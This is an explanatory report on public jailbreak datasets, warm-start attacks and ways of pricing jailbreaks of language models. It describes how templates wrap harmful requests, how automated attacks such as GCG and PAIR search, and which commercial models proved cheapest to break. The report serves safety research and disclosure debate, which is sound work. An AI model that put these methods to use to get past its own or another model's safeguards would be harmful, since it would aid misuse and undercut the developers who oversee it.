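# Public jailbreak collections, warm starts and the cost of attacking language models

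## What are public jailbreak collections and warm starts?

A public jailbreak collection is a dataset, code repository or forum archive of inputs that people have used to get past the safeguards of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Hobbyists began posting these inputs soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Academic researchers then copied and sorted them and built more from them, and one compilation now holds 445,752 entries. A search for jailbreaks that work on a new model is a warm start if the attacker begins from this material and a cold start otherwise.

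Whether it is wise to publish jailbreak collections depends on how much work a warm start saves, how long that saving lasts as developers replace their models, and whether the collections help defenders more than attackers.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and judges

Developers safeguard a model in two main ways. They train it to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters and monitors that check what users type and what the model writes. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help that these safeguards should have blocked.

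Suppose a developer does not want its model to spoil detective novels. It trains the model to decline when a reader asks who the murderer is, and adds a filter that checks the answers for spoilers. A reader asks directly, and the model refuses. The reader then asks for a letter in which the detective tells an old friend about the case. This second request is a jailbreak, because the model names the murderer in the letter and the filter misses it.

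In many jailbreaks, the attacker wraps a request in other text. As *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes it, the request itself stays the same, so it is as harmful inside the wrapper as outside. A wrapper with a blank where the request goes is a template, and one template can be used for any number of requests. Other jailbreaks disguise or encode the request itself.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap but differ. In their survey *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's own safety training. Prompt injection mixes the attacker's text with an application's or user's instructions so that the model follows the attacker instead. Getting a translation tool to write code is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the tool's rules.

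A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. In the example, it would be a single way of asking for the letter that gives away nearly every novel in the shop. An attacker who has one does not need to find a new jailbreak for each question. Studies disagree on how many requests it has to work on, so the term means little unless a study states its threshold.

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it gets a harmful answer. If the letter reveals the murderer in 30 novels out of 100, the rate is 30%. A person or model, called the judge, decides what counts as a success, because the letter might name the wrong person or hint too vaguely for any reader to guess. Large studies usually use a model as the judge because they have thousands of answers to score.

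The same judge can score the same answers very differently depending on how the attacker's goal is described. In *SoK*, another survey of the field, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) took saved answers from one attack and scored them twice with the judge from the HarmBench test suite. When they gave the judge the full jailbreak as the attacker's goal, it marked 83% to 94% of the answers as harmful, depending on which helper model had written the attack. When they gave it the plain request instead, it marked between 3% and 18% as harmful.

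Human checks show that judges also make different kinds of errors. For *Escaping Alignment* (2026), researchers labelled 500 answers from a small open model by hand. Only 14% of the answers flagged by the Granite judge were actually harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench judge. But the HarmBench judge missed many more harmful answers. Of those that at least one of the two judges flagged, it caught 30% and Granite caught 85%. Success rates from different studies can't safely be compared unless the studies used the same judge.

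Attacks also differ in whether they respond to the target. A static attack uses a fixed prompt, so the reader sends the same letter request to every chatbot, whatever the replies. In an adaptive attack, the reader studies each refusal and changes the letter to a diary entry or a newspaper report until the name appears. Hong and colleagues note that adaptive attacks need more queries and, often, a second language model to do the rewriting.

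Warm starts fit most naturally with adaptive attacks, because a search needs a starting point. A seed is an earlier prompt or technique from which an attacker builds a new attack. *GPTFUZZER* (2023), which introduced an automated tool for generating jailbreaks, used 77 existing templates as its first seeds. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) started with 79 templates from a shared online repository. It removed near-copies and templates that altered the request, which left 74, then set aside ten to train one component and used the other 64 for the search.

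### What an attacker can reuse

The simplest kind of reuse is to copy an exact prompt, insert a request and send it. The attacker doesn't need to understand why the prompt works. This is also the easiest kind for developers to stop, because they can find the same text and train or filter against it. Many prompts from 2023 had largely stopped working on ChatGPT by November of that year.

A prompt's mechanism is the reason it works. In the detective example, the model treats the spoiler as part of a writing task and does not recognise the question it would normally decline. A reader who understands this can write a new letter that shares no sentence with the old one. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collects mechanisms separately from prompts. Its researchers read about 200 jailbreaks from real chat logs and identified 35 tactics. They then had GPT-4 look for those tactics, and for new ones, in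 nearly 17,000 prompts. It found 105,438 uses of a tactic, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters by the similarity of their definitions. A different similarity threshold would change the number of clusters, so 5,688 is not a count of separate weaknesses.

An attacker can also reuse a record of which techniques work on which models. For example, a note might record that a particular prompt works on one shop's chatbot but never on another's. The note doesn't contain an attack, but an attacker can use it to decide what to try first. Early records were informal. Users of JailbreakChat, a website that stopped updating after May 2023, voted on which prompts worked on ChatGPT.

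Hong and colleagues have since published a far more systematic collection, PromptSecurity-Eval. It holds 166,200 results from 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence, each tried on the same 100 harmful requests. Each result includes the model's answer, the judges' verdicts and the settings. With no added defence, the weakest of 16 attacks succeeded 6% of the time on average and the strongest 56%, across six models that the researchers could reach only through a public interface. The record might therefore be useful to an attacker, who would otherwise have to find out by trial which attacks work best. However, the models tested include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have overtaken.

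Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) rank 912 jailbreak strategies by effectiveness for each type of cyberattack. Their score combines how close the finished prompt stays in meaning to the original request with how harmful a classifier rates the prompt. Neither part depends on a target model's answer. The ranking may help someone choose among strategies, but it is weaker evidence that a strategy works than a log of tests on real models.

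A list of harmful requests is different from a jailbreak collection or a warm start. AdvBench, one of the most widely used lists, contains 520 harmful instructions. Researchers give such requests to a model to see whether it refuses, just as a tester might ask the detective chatbot for the murderer in 520 novels. The list doesn't help anyone get the model to answer.

Dataset names blur this distinction. *ClearHarm*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, has the subtitle "A more challenging jailbreak dataset", but it consists of 179 plain requests about weapons and malicious code. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public test suite, however, keeps its 100 harmful requests in a separate set. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a test of a new defence, lists those 100 requests separately from 582 jailbreaks published with the same suite and 390 prompts of the "DAN" ("Do Anything Now") type, the best-known family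 of early role-playing jailbreaks.

### The main collections

People write jailbreak datasets by hand, gather them from the internet or generate them with language models, according to the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025). The four collections most relevant to this report range from mostly gathered to almost entirely generated.

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds from 14 sources, including Reddit and Discord communities, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own tags. Three people then labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly. Jailbreaks were a new phenomenon, and the researchers wanted to describe who writes them, how they spread and how well they work.

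Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. The researchers also grouped the prompts by similarity into 131 "communities".

WildJailbreak, released with *WildTeaming at Scale*, is a safety-training dataset of about 262,000 examples, fewer than a third of which are jailbreaks. The jailbreak tactics came from human users in two large public sets of chat logs, but language models wrote the prompts. The researchers had GPT-4 write 50,050 plain harmful requests. Two models then rewrote those requests using between two and seven randomly chosen tactics each, which gave 82,728 jailbreaks after filtering. The rest are harmless examples that teach a model not to refuse too much: 50,050 ordinary requests that sound dangerous, and 78,706 that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful.

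Hong and colleagues compiled JailbreakDB from 48 sources while surveying the literature, and they describe it as the largest publicly available jailbreak dataset. It has 445,752 entries labelled as jailbreaks and more than a million harmless prompts for comparison. Each entry has a source label, and another column shows whether the prompt uses an evasion tactic or is simply a harmful request.

Hossain and colleagues generated the 114,000 prompts in their 2026 release by applying each of their 912 strategies to each of 125 harmful requests from an existing dataset, JailBreakV-28K. They call these requests seeds, so a seed here is a request rather than an earlier attack. Six language models then voted on which of 14 types of cyberattack each request belonged to. The researchers built the set to test models' security at scale and to train other models to write jailbreaks automatically.

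### How later collections absorb earlier ones

These four are not independent. Hossain and colleagues extracted their 912 strategies from WildJailbreak, whose tactics came from users' chat logs. A prompt in the 2026 release may therefore derive from something a person typed to a chatbot in 2023, after two rounds of processing by language models.

JailbreakDB also absorbed WildJailbreak. It lists 134,778 entries from that source, exactly the sum of WildJailbreak's 82,728 jailbreaks, 50,050 plain harmful requests and 2,000 jailbreaks held back for testing. About one in nine of JailbreakDB's "jailbreak" entries is therefore a plain harmful request from WildJailbreak. Several smaller sources, including AdvBench, add more plain requests. JailbreakDB also has 1,398 entries labeled DAN and credited to Shen and colleagues, so it appears to include nearly all of their 1,405 community jailbreaks.

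Researchers have reused a few dozen jailbreak prompts from the first half of 2023 for years. The oldest chain of reuse starts with JailbreakChat, a site where Shen and colleagues counted 79 prompts. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), one of the first academic studies of the subject, took 78 prompts from it. *GPTFUZZER* took its 77 seeds from an earlier academic set of templates that people had shared online. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of how to detect jailbreaks as they change, used 76 unique prompts from JailbreakChat and found that some prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection were variants of them.

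Lists of requests also reuse entries from earlier lists. Of the 100 requests in *JailbreakBench*, 18 came from AdvBench, 27 came from HarmBench and a related competition, and 55 were new. JailbreakDB has 55 entries from *JailbreakBench*'s list, as we would expect if JailbreakDB's compilers had removed the requests they already had.

Reusing prompts from earlier collections makes results easier to compare, but two collections drawn from the same source are not independent tests. A defence that blocks both may have learned to recognise only the small family of prompts they share.

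### Why size overstates variety

Most of the large counts of jailbreak prompts come from applying each of a set of templates or techniques to every request on a list and counting each result as a separate prompt. Defence studies such as *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) and *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) build their test sets this way. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025), which compares styles of template, and *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023), an early attempt to classify jailbreaks, do the same.

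| Source | Templates or techniques | Requests or inputs | Resulting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 912 | 125 | 114,000 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | 12 | 808 | 9,696 |
| *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* | 37 | 100 | 3,700 |
| *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* | 6 | 520 | 3,120 |
| *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* | 20 | 22 | 440 |

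The gap between the number of techniques and the number of prompts is even wider in JailbreakDB, which attributes 40,245 entries to *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, a paper that describes 55 hand-picked jailbreaks. The four largest of JailbreakDB's 48 sources supply about 81% of its entries.

Public collections also contain repeated templates. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* drew on two snapshots of the collection by Shen and colleagues plus one other public set, and kept 257 templates after filtering for length and content and removing those with the same opening. *WildTeaming at Scale* counted tactics in several collections by the same method, which allows a more direct comparison. An early release of 666 community jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues contained 510 distinct clusters of tactics, while a larger set of 1,400 jailbreak prompts from TrustLLM, a benchmark of model trustworthiness,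 contained only 280.

Near-duplicates are also a weakness of request lists. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of AdvBench's requests are nearly identical to others on the list. The share was 16% for HarmBench, compared with 3.5% for an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

One way to correct for repetition is to calculate an effective number of attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) breaks each jailbreak into the basic techniques that compose it and ignores any technique that all the candidates share. The similarity of two jailbreaks is then the number of remaining techniques they have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. If $w_v$ is the weight given to jailbreak $v$ and $\mathbf{R}$ is the table of similarities between every pair, the effective number is

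$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_v w_v\right)^2}{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{w}}$$

Applying five unrelated templates to 20 requests each produces 100 prompts, which have equal weight here. Prompts from the same template have a similarity of 1, and prompts from different templates have a similarity of 0. The numerator is 100 squared, or 10,000, and the denominator is five blocks of 20 times 20, or 2,000. The effective number is 10,000 divided by 2,000, or five, which matches the number of templates.

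By this logic, Hossain and colleagues' 114,000 prompts contain at most 912 distinct approaches, which is still a lot, and fewer if some of the strategies share techniques. Combining each template with many requests is useful for testing, because a jailbreak that works for one request may fail for another. But an attacker who already has the templates and a list of requests gains almost nothing from the combined prompts.

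Collections also contain attempts that failed. JailbreakDB's label marks a prompt as a jailbreak attempt, whether or not it worked. In work on prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 distinct attack instructions, many of them entries to public competitions. In the two competitions for which they give a figure, only about 2% of the distinct entries achieved their goal. Those contests were hard and injection is a different problem, so the rate for jailbreak collections could be much higher. Still, the example shows that a long list of attempts is far less useful to an attacker than a short list of prompts that worked.

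### Why researchers publish them

Published prompts let one team check another team's results. Hong and colleagues argue that an attack's success rate also depends on the model, the defence, the requests, the judge and the settings. Two teams who each use private prompts can't tell whether their results differ because of the defence or because of the test. Hong and colleagues ran their main experiment on 100 fixed requests and used none of JailbreakDB's hundreds of thousands of entries. The comparison was fair because every attack faced the same requests.

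The same reasoning applies to comparing defences. Because the collections are uneven, a random sample of JailbreakDB would test a defence mostly on prompts from four sources. Hong and colleagues recommend sampling as evenly as possible across sources, reporting the result for each source and weighting them equally in the average. To compare attacks, they recommend taking only the plain requests and applying every attack to the same set.

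Collections can also help researchers find unreported jailbreaks. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) describes a tool for searching large sets of chat logs. The tool uses 666 published jailbreaks as a reference, so an analyst can see whether a suspicious message resembles a known one.

Safety training is the other main purpose. *WildTeaming at Scale* points out that leading developers keep their safety training data private, even when they release their models, so academic groups and small developers need public examples to train a model to resist jailbreaks. In the paper's tests, training on WildJailbreak made an open model more resistant. Hong and colleagues accept that their release could also make safeguards easier to bypass, but they judge that the benefits justify the risk. They ask users to respect the original licences and to test only where they have authorisation.

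## How is the cost of a jailbreak measured?

Suppose two chatbots are meant not to spoil detective novels. One names the murderer in reply to a reader's first message, while the other refuses nine times and names the murderer after the tenth message. If a tester allows ten messages per novel and records only whether any of them worked, both chatbots get the same attack success rate. But the second chatbot took ten times the effort to break, and a warm start is supposed to reduce that effort.

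The rate also depends on what the tester counts as a try. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, therefore gives two figures for the same automated attacks: the share of attempts that got a harmful answer, and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. For cyberattacks and influence operations, attempts rarely worked, but at least one succeeded in most scenarios. For biology and chemistry, at least one succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios.

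Attack success rates are least informative at 0% and 100%. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) tested four small open models, which all scored 0% on plain requests. With 18 templates applied, three of them scored 100%. The researchers then estimated how much harmful text each model could produce across all the replies it might plausibly give, on a scale where lower is safer. Under the same templates, one of the three models at 100% scored 0.78 and the other two scored 0.91.

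### Queries, computation, dollars and hours

Researchers measure effort in four main units. The simplest is the number of queries, or attempts, sent to the target. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of working, an attacker would need $1/p$ attempts on average. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists success rates per attempt for a November 2026 competition, ranging from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Under the same assumption, an attacker would need an average of about 333 attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra and nine against Nemotron.

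Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from refusals and some requests are harder than others. Counting successes as the number of attempts grows is more informative. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) does this for limits of 10 to 100 attempts per request. Stronger models took far more attempts to break, and extra attempts soon stopped helping on weaker models.

Counting queries to the target also leaves out the work an attack does between them, such as calls to other models. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) counted these calls for several automated attacks. In the first stage of its tests, TAP made about 39 calls per starting prompt to write and sort its attempts, and six more to a judge. PAIR made about seven calls of the first kind and eight to a judge. Two attacks that send the target the same number of queries may therefore have very different costs.

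Researchers put all of this work on one scale by counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a language model, for the target, the judge and any helper model. Unlike running time, this count doesn't depend on the hardware. Running times can also leave out preparation. For example, *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports the average time to generate one jailbreak but excludes any one-time processing and training.

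Dollars are easier to interpret. Published studies spend most of their money on judging. *AutoRISE* (2026), which used an AI agent to develop attack strategies, spent $115.85 on model access over two runs, with judging accounting for between 54% and 72%. Testing the finished strategies on another model cost only $1 to $3. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) spent about $600, including about $400 on more than 72,000 calls to a judge, and about $150 more on developing the method. An attacker with one question could read the answers instead of paying a judge, so research budgets may overstate what that attacker would spend.

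Published results could be valuable partly because of the gap between *AutoRISE*'s two prices. Whoever finds the strategies pays the larger price once, and later users pay only the smaller one. Records of which jailbreaks work can be even more expensive to produce. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) estimates that repeating its study would take about 107,000 hours on a single graphics processor, because it covers 980 jailbreak-model pairs at up to 110 hours each. An attacker would not need such a thorough record, but readers of the published results get it for free.

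The fourth unit is expert time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), records how long the institute's specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. For biological misuse, they took 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. In the shorter test, they found and applied a weakness that was already public, whereas the longer test required a new jailbreak. The warm start appears to have saved time, but the two systems also had different safeguards, so the times don't show how much of the difference came from using a public weakness.

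Measuring in hours includes time spent thinking, which the other units miss, but the result depends on the attacker and the topic. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's tests, Davies gave times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use. The grade does not measure cost, although ease of use is related to it.

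### How much computation does a jailbreak take?

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to replace the success rate with a measure of computation. The idea comes from cryptography, where engineers rate a system by the work needed to break it.

In the researchers' tests, an attack sends a prompt and a judge scores the answer. If the attack fails, it tries again, up to ten times. The researchers estimate the computation for each pass through a model as $2NL$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and $L$ is the length of the text in tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with 7 billion parameters that handles 250 tokens therefore uses about 3.5 trillion operations, or 3.5 TFLOPs.

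Let $R(\lambda)$ be the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded within $\lambda$ attempts, and $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ the average computation spent per request by that point. Plotting $R$ against $\bar{C}$ as $\lambda$ rises gives a risk-compute curve. The main summary figure is the computation at which the curve first reaches 50% risk:

$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\left\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\right\}$$

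For example, suppose each attempt takes 5 TFLOPs and an attacker has four requests. One succeeds at the first attempt, one at the second, one at the sixth and one never. After up to two attempts at each request, half of the requests have succeeded. The attacker has used 5 TFLOPs on one request and 10 on each of the other three, so the compute to 50% risk is the average, 8.75 TFLOPs per request.

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three kinds of attack. JailBroken picks at random from a small set of fixed templates. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal. GCG uses the target's internal calculations to adjust text added to the request, and tries 128 changes at every step. The table shows the compute to 50% risk on the study's 200 HarmBench requests, with the success rate after ten attempts in brackets.

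| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 8B, before fine-tuning | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu3 8B, after example answers | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu3 8B, after preference training | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
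| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B, with extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Attacks with the same success rate needed very different amounts of computation. Every attack eventually succeeded on every request to the untuned Tulu3 model, but GCG needed 6.4 times as much computation as the templates to reach 50% success, and about 20 times as much on the final version of Tulu3. The attack that needed the least computation in the study was also the one that depends most directly on reusing old material.

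Tulu3 was hardest to jailbreak after developers had trained it on example answers. It became easier to jailbreak after they trained it on people's preferences between answers, and template attacks became easier still after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks, and that rewards for correct results may weaken a model's tendency to refuse.

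Larger Qwen2.5 models take more compute to jailbreak. From the smallest model to the largest, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much compute, and GCG makes more than a hundred passes per attempt. The 20-fold rise therefore doesn't mean that GCG needed 20 times as many attempts. In a template attack, much of the compute goes to the judge, which stays the same size whatever the target.

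Extra safety training on Qwen3 4B raised the cost of PAIR by 43% and of the template attack by 16%, but made GCG more effective. Under the template attack, the cost of jailbreaking the safety-trained model varied about fivefold between types of harm, and was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime. The main patterns recurred on JailbreakBench's requests, some of which overlap with HarmBench's.

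The researchers also tested whether an attacker could do the heavy computation on one model and use the result on another. They ran GCG on an open model, called the surrogate, and sent the resulting prompts to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed commercial model. The prompts worked on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The success rate rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so further computation on the surrogate did not help.

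The paper names two surrogates for the same experiment. The description of the experiment gives Tulu3-8B-DPO, but the results, table and chart all give Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has one-sixteenth as many parameters. The smaller model is more likely because those three agree. Either way, the saving is unknown, because the paper gives no figure for running GCG directly on Qwen3-8B.

The success rates may be too high, especially for PAIR. The judge receives the rewritten prompt but not the original request, so it can't detect when the attack has drifted from its goal. One of the paper's examples of success is an ordinary guide to downloading open-source software, which was not the attacker's goal. The study also covers only small open models and at most ten attempts, so its figures can't be used to estimate the resources needed to attack a leading commercial system.

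### What did it cost to jailbreak four leading models?

In July 2026, FAR.AI priced attacks on commercial systems for *AI Security Leaderboard*. Its researchers collected 67 techniques from papers, code repositories and online communities, and added a small number of their own. They usually adapted a technique instead of copying a prompt. The set consists of 23 ways to frame a request, 21 additions that strengthen the framing, 17 ways to transform the text or convert it to another medium, and six fixed follow-up messages.

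These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500 based on what tends to work in practice. Both sets covered the 23 framings evenly, and every attack was static.

There were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber. Half asked for specialised technical content and half were openly malicious. FAR.AI counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one domain.

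Running every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a three-stage funnel, applied separately to each model and domain:

1. They tried each combination on eight requests from the domain and kept it if at least four worked.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 different requests and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and applied the 75% bar.

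Three automated judges scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and an answer had to pass all three to count as a jailbreak. On 600 answers that people had labelled, the judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so the study probably undercounts successes.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert choices |
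|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert pool was half the size of the random one, so the difference between the two searches is larger than it first appears. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's advantage came from consistently using a few effective techniques and leaving out those that rarely help. Both searches did best on the same models and domains, so the expert had not found new kinds of weakness.

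Filters may explain part of the difference between domains. When the researchers sent biological requests without a jailbreak, all four systems blocked more than 80% of them before the model began to answer. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's filters blocked almost nothing in the other four domains, and random search found jailbreaks in all four.

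FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but some may still have existed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave explained that the test was deliberately not the hardest one possible.

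### Why does the same study give several prices?

FAR.AI's best-known figure is an average of $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. The researchers divided their spending on random search against the model by the 63 universal jailbreaks they found, which implies a total of about $3,650. The same calculation gives $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or about $5,000 for 18 jailbreaks.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, also gives a price of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. A single domain can be cheaper than the whole because a jailbreak that works in several domains counts only once in the overall average but counts in the average for each of those domains. If a tester spends $100 in each of two domains and finds ten jailbreaks that work in both, the overall average is $200 divided by ten, or $20, but the average within each domain is $100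 divided by ten, or $10.

In the technical report, a jailbreak counted if it was universal in at least one of the five domains. Most of those found by random search worked in just one, and none was universal in biology. The report therefore doesn't support the announcement's claim that the $58 was enough for an attack that worked across every domain.

An attacker who needs only one jailbreak faces a different cost from the average over 63. FAR.AI therefore also modelled someone who works through the combinations in random order and stops at the first that proves reliable:

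| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by the simple average, but the most expensive of its four breakable domains under the single-attacker model. This is probably because the single-attacker model gives less weight to jailbreaks that resemble one another or barely clear the 75% threshold, while the simple average counts each of them in full.

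The "over $14,200" entries come from a statistical rule for searches that find nothing. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 random combinations and none is a universal jailbreak. If the true share of universal jailbreaks were $p$, the chance of finding none would be about $e^{-1000p}$, which is 5% when $p$ is 3 in 1,000. The tester can be 95% confident that the share is no higher than that, and that an attacker would need to try at least 333 combinations on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing one combination gives a minimum average cost.

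This minimum applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could still spend less. It covers only attacks built from the same techniques in the same way. The minimum is the same for Grok 4.5 in biology as for Claude Fable 5 in every domain, so it can't show which is better protected.

In its announcement, FAR.AI claims a more than hundredfold gap between models, but it compares a simple average of $58 with a modelled minimum of $14,000. In the table, which uses one method throughout, the minimum is 69 to 139 times the cost for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain.

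### How is the dollar estimate calculated?

The modelled attacker first tries each combination eight times and drops it if fewer than half the attempts succeed. Combinations that pass get 95 more attempts, for a total of 103. This is the smallest total at which a jailbreak with a true success rate of 75% has at most a 5% chance of being accepted as better than 75%, while one with a true rate of 85% has at least an 80% chance.

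If a share $\bar{s}$ of the combinations pass the screen, the average number of attempts per combination is $8 + 95\bar{s}$. The expected cost is then

$$\text{cost} = \bar{c} \times \left(8 + 95\bar{s}\right) \times \frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v} \times \frac{N_{\text{ind}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average price of an attempt and $|V|$ is the number of combinations in the pool. The weight $w_v$ is the probability that combination $v$ passes both tests, so the sum of the weights is the expected number of usable jailbreaks. Dividing $|V|$ by that sum gives the number of combinations the attacker should expect to try.

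The last term corrects for near-duplicates. $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of attacks described earlier, and $N_{\text{ind}}$ is the same number calculated as if no two attacks shared a technique. The ratio is 1 when the successful jailbreaks are all different and rises as they become more alike.

An invented example shows how a warm start would enter this formula. Suppose each attempt costs $0.02 and the successful jailbreaks are all different. An attacker starting cold expects to try 500 candidates, of which 5% pass the screen. Each candidate takes $8 + 95 \times 0.05 = 12.75$ attempts on average, so the search takes 6,375 attempts and costs $127.50.

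Now suppose that building candidates from good seeds makes one in 50 work instead of one in 500, and that 10% pass the screen. Each candidate takes $8 + 95 \times 0.10 = 17.5$ attempts on average, so 50 of them take 875 attempts, which cost $17.50. The attacker tries a tenth as many candidates but pays about a seventh of the original price, because better candidates pass the screen more often and go on to the longer test. If the successful seeds were similar enough to make the correction 2, the price would be $35.

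The correction for near-duplicates is debatable. An attacker who draws at random from a pool with ten working jailbreaks will find one equally fast whether or not the ten are alike. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool, which might lack the idea all ten share.

Careful screening affects the result much more. FAR.AI also estimated costs for an attacker who skips the screening and gives every combination all 103 attempts, which made jailbreaks about five to 11 times as expensive. In chemistry, for example, the cost for Grok 4.5 rose from $102 to $719. Changing these settings greatly changed the dollar amounts but never the order of the models. Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimates are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

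### What do the measures leave out?

FAR.AI's prices cover access to the models. FAR.AI assumes that the attacker already has its software for combining techniques, sending prompts and scoring answers. An attacker without those tools would have to build them or do the work by hand. In the invented example, seeds save $110, which would pay for only a few hours of skilled work. If published material also spares the attacker some of the work of building tools or running attacks by hand, it could easily save more in labour than in queries.

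The prices also leave out the risk of getting caught. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts in all, and a developer that watches for misuse might ban an ordinary account after a fraction of that number. The attacker would then need new accounts, and perhaps new ways to pay for them. A warm start that requires fewer attempts would reduce this risk as well as the price, but none of the four units measures the reduction in risk.

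None of the units measures the attacker's skill, although expert time assumes it. In Gray Swan's competition figures, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models, but only 1,179 people ever got past the safeguards. Dividing the messages by the total number of successes gives about 36 messages per success. This average doesn't describe the roughly three-quarters of participants who never succeeded.

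A successful jailbreak also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The FAR.AI judges checked whether answers were specific, relevant and complete enough to be useful, but not whether they were true. AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks extract information almost as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards, so not checking accuracy may matter less for strong jailbreaks. With weaker ones, an attacker who can't recognise a wrong answer may spend money and get nothing useful.

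FAR.AI did not run a search without the public material, which is the most important omission for estimating what public collections save. Both of its pools used the same mostly public techniques, so even the random search was a warm start. The $58 is therefore the cost of a jailbreak with that material available, with no cold-start cost to compare it with. The expert's much higher success rate shows the value of knowing which techniques to combine, but FAR.AI did not price the expert's time.

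## How much does a warm start save in controlled tests?

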